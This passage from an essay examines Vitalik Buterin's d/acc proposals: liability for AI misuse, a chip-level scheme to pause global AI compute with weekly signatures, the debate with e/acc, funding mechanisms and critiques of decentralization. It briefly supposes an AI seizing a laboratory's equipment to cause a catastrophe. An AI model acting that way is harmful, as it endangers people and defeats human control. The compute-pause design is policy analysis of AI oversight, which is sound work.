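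Tying liability to control suits open weights, since a developer gives up control by publishing. But a company that kept a dangerous model on its servers could be liable for failing to stop a misuse, while one that published the same model might owe less because it could no longer stop anything. Buterin answers that the most powerful models will probably be closed anyway. If he is wrong, he says, holding companies liable for the models they run would do little good but not much harm. He does not address the problem that victims would then have nobody to sue.

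He would make the owners of hacked equipment liable too. If an AI took over a laboratory's machines and used them to cause a catastrophe, the laboratory would have to pay, giving laboratories a reason to secure their machines. This could be hard on a clinic with no security staff, but it would create paying customers for defence, which d/acc otherwise lacks.

If liability looked too weak, Buterin would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for one or two years at a critical moment. He suggests that it could work like this:

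1. Manufacturers put a tamper-resistant component into every AI chip made for data centres, leaving consumer hardware alone.
2. The chip keeps running only if it receives three valid signatures each week.
3. Three major international bodies issue the signatures, and at least one of them has no military ties.
4. The signatures are the same for every chip, so nobody can keep one data centre running and leave the others off.
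5. If any of the three bodies refuses to sign, all the chips stop.

The fourth step addresses his worry about exemptions, because an army's chips would stop along with everyone else's. The target is below 100 percent so that laptops don't need kill switches. The largest training runs have been growing about fivefold a year. If they shrank in proportion to the available chips, a tenfold cut would undo about 17 months of growth and a hundredfold cut about 34 months.

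The effect on open-weight models would depend on their size. A small model at home would keep working, but hosts run the largest ones on the same industrial chips as closed models, so both would shut down together. A dissident who relied on a hosted copy of Kimi K3 would lose access if three distant institutions failed to agree.

Buterin calls both measures temporary. He expects that whatever people can do on a supercomputer will probably be possible on a laptop about five years later, so a pause can only gain time to build defences. He doesn't explain how he arrived at five years, and that may be too long, since Epoch AI put the lag for models on a single graphics card at a year or less. In either case, a government could delay the spread of a dangerous ability but couldn't plan on preventing it.

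### How far this departs from tools over laws

Timothy May wanted tools because he expected to lose votes. Buterin departs sharply from May by making proposals that need courts to award damages, governments to compel chip makers, and international bodies that people trust. He does so because he thinks the danger may arrive before the defences do.

The pause still has a cypherpunk design, because once the chips are in place, cryptography enforces the rule and no official can make exceptions. Buterin also suggests publishing the signatures on a blockchain. The cypherpunks used cryptography to put individuals beyond a government's reach, whereas he would use it to hold governments to an agreement. But someone must first make every manufacturer install the component, which free software cannot do.

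Buterin has since accepted more uses of state power. His December 2025 essay "Balance of Power" described the state, corporations and the mob as forces that each become dangerous when unchecked. He called his remedy "mandatory diffusion", which according to U.Today's *Ethereum's Buterin Reveals How to Fight 'Soulless' Centralization* means forcing closed systems to become open and work with others. ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies* stresses a version in which outsiders connect their own software to a company's product without the company's permission.

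In November 2026, after voters in ten American states had decided 41 local measures on data centres, Buterin defended the campaigners who want to limit them. He argued that better algorithms would let today's data centres do within four years, or sooner, what bigger ones could do in two. The delay would be short, he said, and the world needed the time to protect itself against hacking and disease. These two claims are in tension, because a shorter delay leaves less time to prepare. The argument still makes sense if defenders would use even a year well, and Buterin believes they would. He wrote in 2025 that a year of urgent work can be worth a hundred years of complacency.

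A few weeks later he criticised a plan in which safety-minded laboratories would race ahead of rivals they trust less and then press for a worldwide halt. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he feared the plan would breed mistrust even among those laboratories. He wanted wider defensive capacity, broader access to open-weight AI and "split model weights", which presumably means dividing a model's weights so that no one holds all of them. By the end of 2026 he supported both slower growth in computing power and more open models. These positions are consistent if the danger comes from the most advanced models improving too fast, but less so if it comes from what people can already do with models they download.

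### The argument with Guillaume Verdon

Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who founded the chip company Extropic, helped launch e/acc in 2022 under the name Beff Jezos. The movement's early texts borrow from thermodynamics to describe life and markets as systems that grow by capturing and using energy. They conclude that people should help this process along rather than try to hold it back.

Buterin and Verdon debated on a podcast that Andreessen Horowitz republished in April 2026 as a16z's *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026). The firm invests in both cryptocurrency and AI, and its co-founder Marc Andreessen wrote the manifesto that Buterin had answered, so its audience was likely to favour speed. The organisers' summary, a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos*, describes e/acc as the view that going faster is the only way forward, and d/acc as the view that people should accelerate carefully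 or risk losing control. They also discussed open source, decentralization and whether crypto could help humans and AIs trust one another.

Supporters of both movements fear that a small group will control AI, and both can defend open models for that reason. They disagree about whether anyone can steer the development of AI. If competition overrides everyone's intentions, a laboratory that focuses on defence will lose to one that doesn't, and d/acc is wishful thinking. Buterin wrote on X in February 2026 that he wanted to choose a positive direction instead of "undifferentiated acceleration", according to Coinspeaker's *Vitalik Buterin Outlines Ethereum's Strategic Role in the Future of AI Infrastructure* (2026).

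Nielsen's view has some historical support. He lists asbestos, the gases that damaged the ozone layer and other profitable products that people gave up or restricted. He adds that anyone who justifies building advanced AI by asking what happens if China does it first has already surrendered their judgement to something larger than any person. But governments dealt with those products after the harm had become visible, and they could identify the factories. They may have neither advantage with AI.

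E/acc also fits with open weights more simply than d/acc does, because someone who wants everything to go faster can welcome every release. A follower of Buterin has to consider what each model would make easier, and might reasonably oppose releasing one that helped people design a virus while defending the release of many others.

### Who decides what counts as defence

Anyone who favours defensive technology needs a way to recognise it. Buterin admits that his categories are imperfect, and notes that nuclear weapons favour attackers while nuclear power is neutral. Nielsen thinks the problem is more fundamental. Countries with nuclear weapons have usually described them as defensive, and a government can kill people by withholding a life-saving vaccine. He suggests that asking whose interest a technology serves is often clearer, though people who spread falsehoods frequently believe they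 are helping.

Buterin doesn't propose an office that would classify inventions. He relies mostly on persuading engineers and on funding, including a method called quadratic funding, which he helped to develop. Supporters give small sums to projects, and a matching fund raises each project's total to

(√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

where c₁ to cₙ are the individual gifts. A hundred people who give $1 each secure (100 × 1)² = $10,000 for their project, while one person who gives $100 secures only (√100)² = $100. In practice, organisers shrink the matching payments to fit the money they have. The formula rewards breadth of support, so no committee has to decide what is valuable.

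Quadratic funding doesn't work as well for deciding what is harmful. When some of the money in one Ethereum funding round went to Twitter personalities, Buterin proposed letting people pay to reduce a project's share, and many participants hated the idea. He concluded that groups without a central authority are far better at giving praise than assigning blame. That is a serious problem for d/acc, because keeping dangerous technology from getting ahead means judging some projects harmful. Quadratic funding also favours visible projects, while the unglamorous software that everything else relies on gets little.

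For that reason he has since tried "deep funding". Jurors answer narrow questions, such as which of two programs contributed more to a third, and competing AI models fill in the thousands of comparisons the jurors have no time for. The method uses the models that agree best with the jurors. This spreads the judging more widely, though whoever picks the jurors and the starting projects keeps a good deal of influence.

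Defensive technology is also hard to fund. Nielsen calls safety a public good, which everybody benefits from and too few pay for, and notes that the makers of Covid vaccines captured almost none of the value they created. Some investors are still trying to fund it. Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people start businesses, opened a programme for defensive technology in 2024, with living expenses for 12 weeks and an option to invest $250,000 in each new company.

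### Whether defence can arrive in time

Buterin told 80,000 Hours in 2024 that strong AI might be five, fifty or five hundred years away and that defensive work was worthwhile in all three cases, since people who gain time by delaying AI need something to do with it. The critics he answered in January 2025 expected superintelligence in about six years, or 2031, while his own hopeful picture of a defended city is set in 2042. A two-year pause would cover only a small part of that eleven-year gap. AI could speed up the building of defences, as he expects, but people would still have to install filters in millions of buildings.

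Nielsen asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", devices that could destroy a civilization and that almost anyone could make once they knew how. He thinks d/acc is sensible if there are none. If some exist, there may be no defence quick enough, and the only protection is never to learn the recipe. Open weights would make this worse, because once a model had worked out a recipe, everyone could get it at once. Buterin would presumably reply that secrecy also fails, as his five-year rule implies, and that the people guarding the recipe might use it.

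### Whether distributed technology distributes power

In *Decentralization* (2019), Nathan Schneider, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado Boulder, argues that people call for decentralization far more often than they define it. He says the word often works as "a rhetorical strategy" that draws attention to some parts of a proposed social order and away from others. Its vagueness attracts people who want quite different things. In *An Incomplete Ambition*, the post that announced the article, he said he had heard the word used to justify a lot of nonsense.

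The history of cryptocurrency supports him. Makarov and Schoar found that at the end of 2020 about 10,000 investors held some 5 million bitcoins, more than a quarter of the supply. In Bitcoin, large holdings don't carry extra votes on the rules. They matter more on Ethereum, where people who deposit more ether check more of the transactions and earn more rewards. They matter even more in projects where each token is a vote, because a dozen people can control a project that runs on ten thousand computers in fifty countries.

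Real decentralized systems also come with significant extra monetary and operational costs, according to DSHR's Blog (2024), although it grants that an ideal one would resist failures and takeovers. Users who want convenience then drift back to large intermediaries. Ethereum's growing ties with Wall Street are a version of this, and Yak Collective's *Vitalik's Balance of Power and Open Stack Essays* argues that Buterin is trying to pull the project back towards its cypherpunk purpose. He said much the same at New Year, when he called on Ethereum to deliver the "world computer" it had promised (Fortune, 2026).

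In *Governable Spaces*, Schneider describes online communities as "implicit feudalism", in which administrators and founders rule their corners of the internet almost without limit, and he wants members to govern them democratically. His criticism extends to free software projects, which have traditionally called such founders "benevolent dictators for life". Buterin has moved towards this view. A summary of "Balance of Power" on Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, reports that he wants every project to design a decentralization model alongside its business model, and that he finds Ethereum's largest deposit services less frightening when they spread operations among many firms and let others veto decisions.

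The comparison with cryptocurrency is partly encouraging for open weights. Only one person can own a given bitcoin at a time, but any number of people can hold the same model, so nobody can corner the supply. People can still corner the chips that run large models and the money that trains new ones. Nielsen adds that skill is also a constraint. His web browser is open source, so in principle he can change it, but in practice he is stuck with what its makers give him. He accepts that AI might return some of this control by rewriting software on request, but he expects most people to find it hard to specify what they want.

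Buterin accepts part of the premise that wide possession protects more than it endangers. He shares the cypherpunks' distrust of central power and their preference for tools that protect people without anyone's permission, and he counts local models among those tools. But he thinks people have to build protection before the danger spreads, with help from courts and perhaps a switch on the world's chips, whereas the cypherpunks could rely on mathematics for it.
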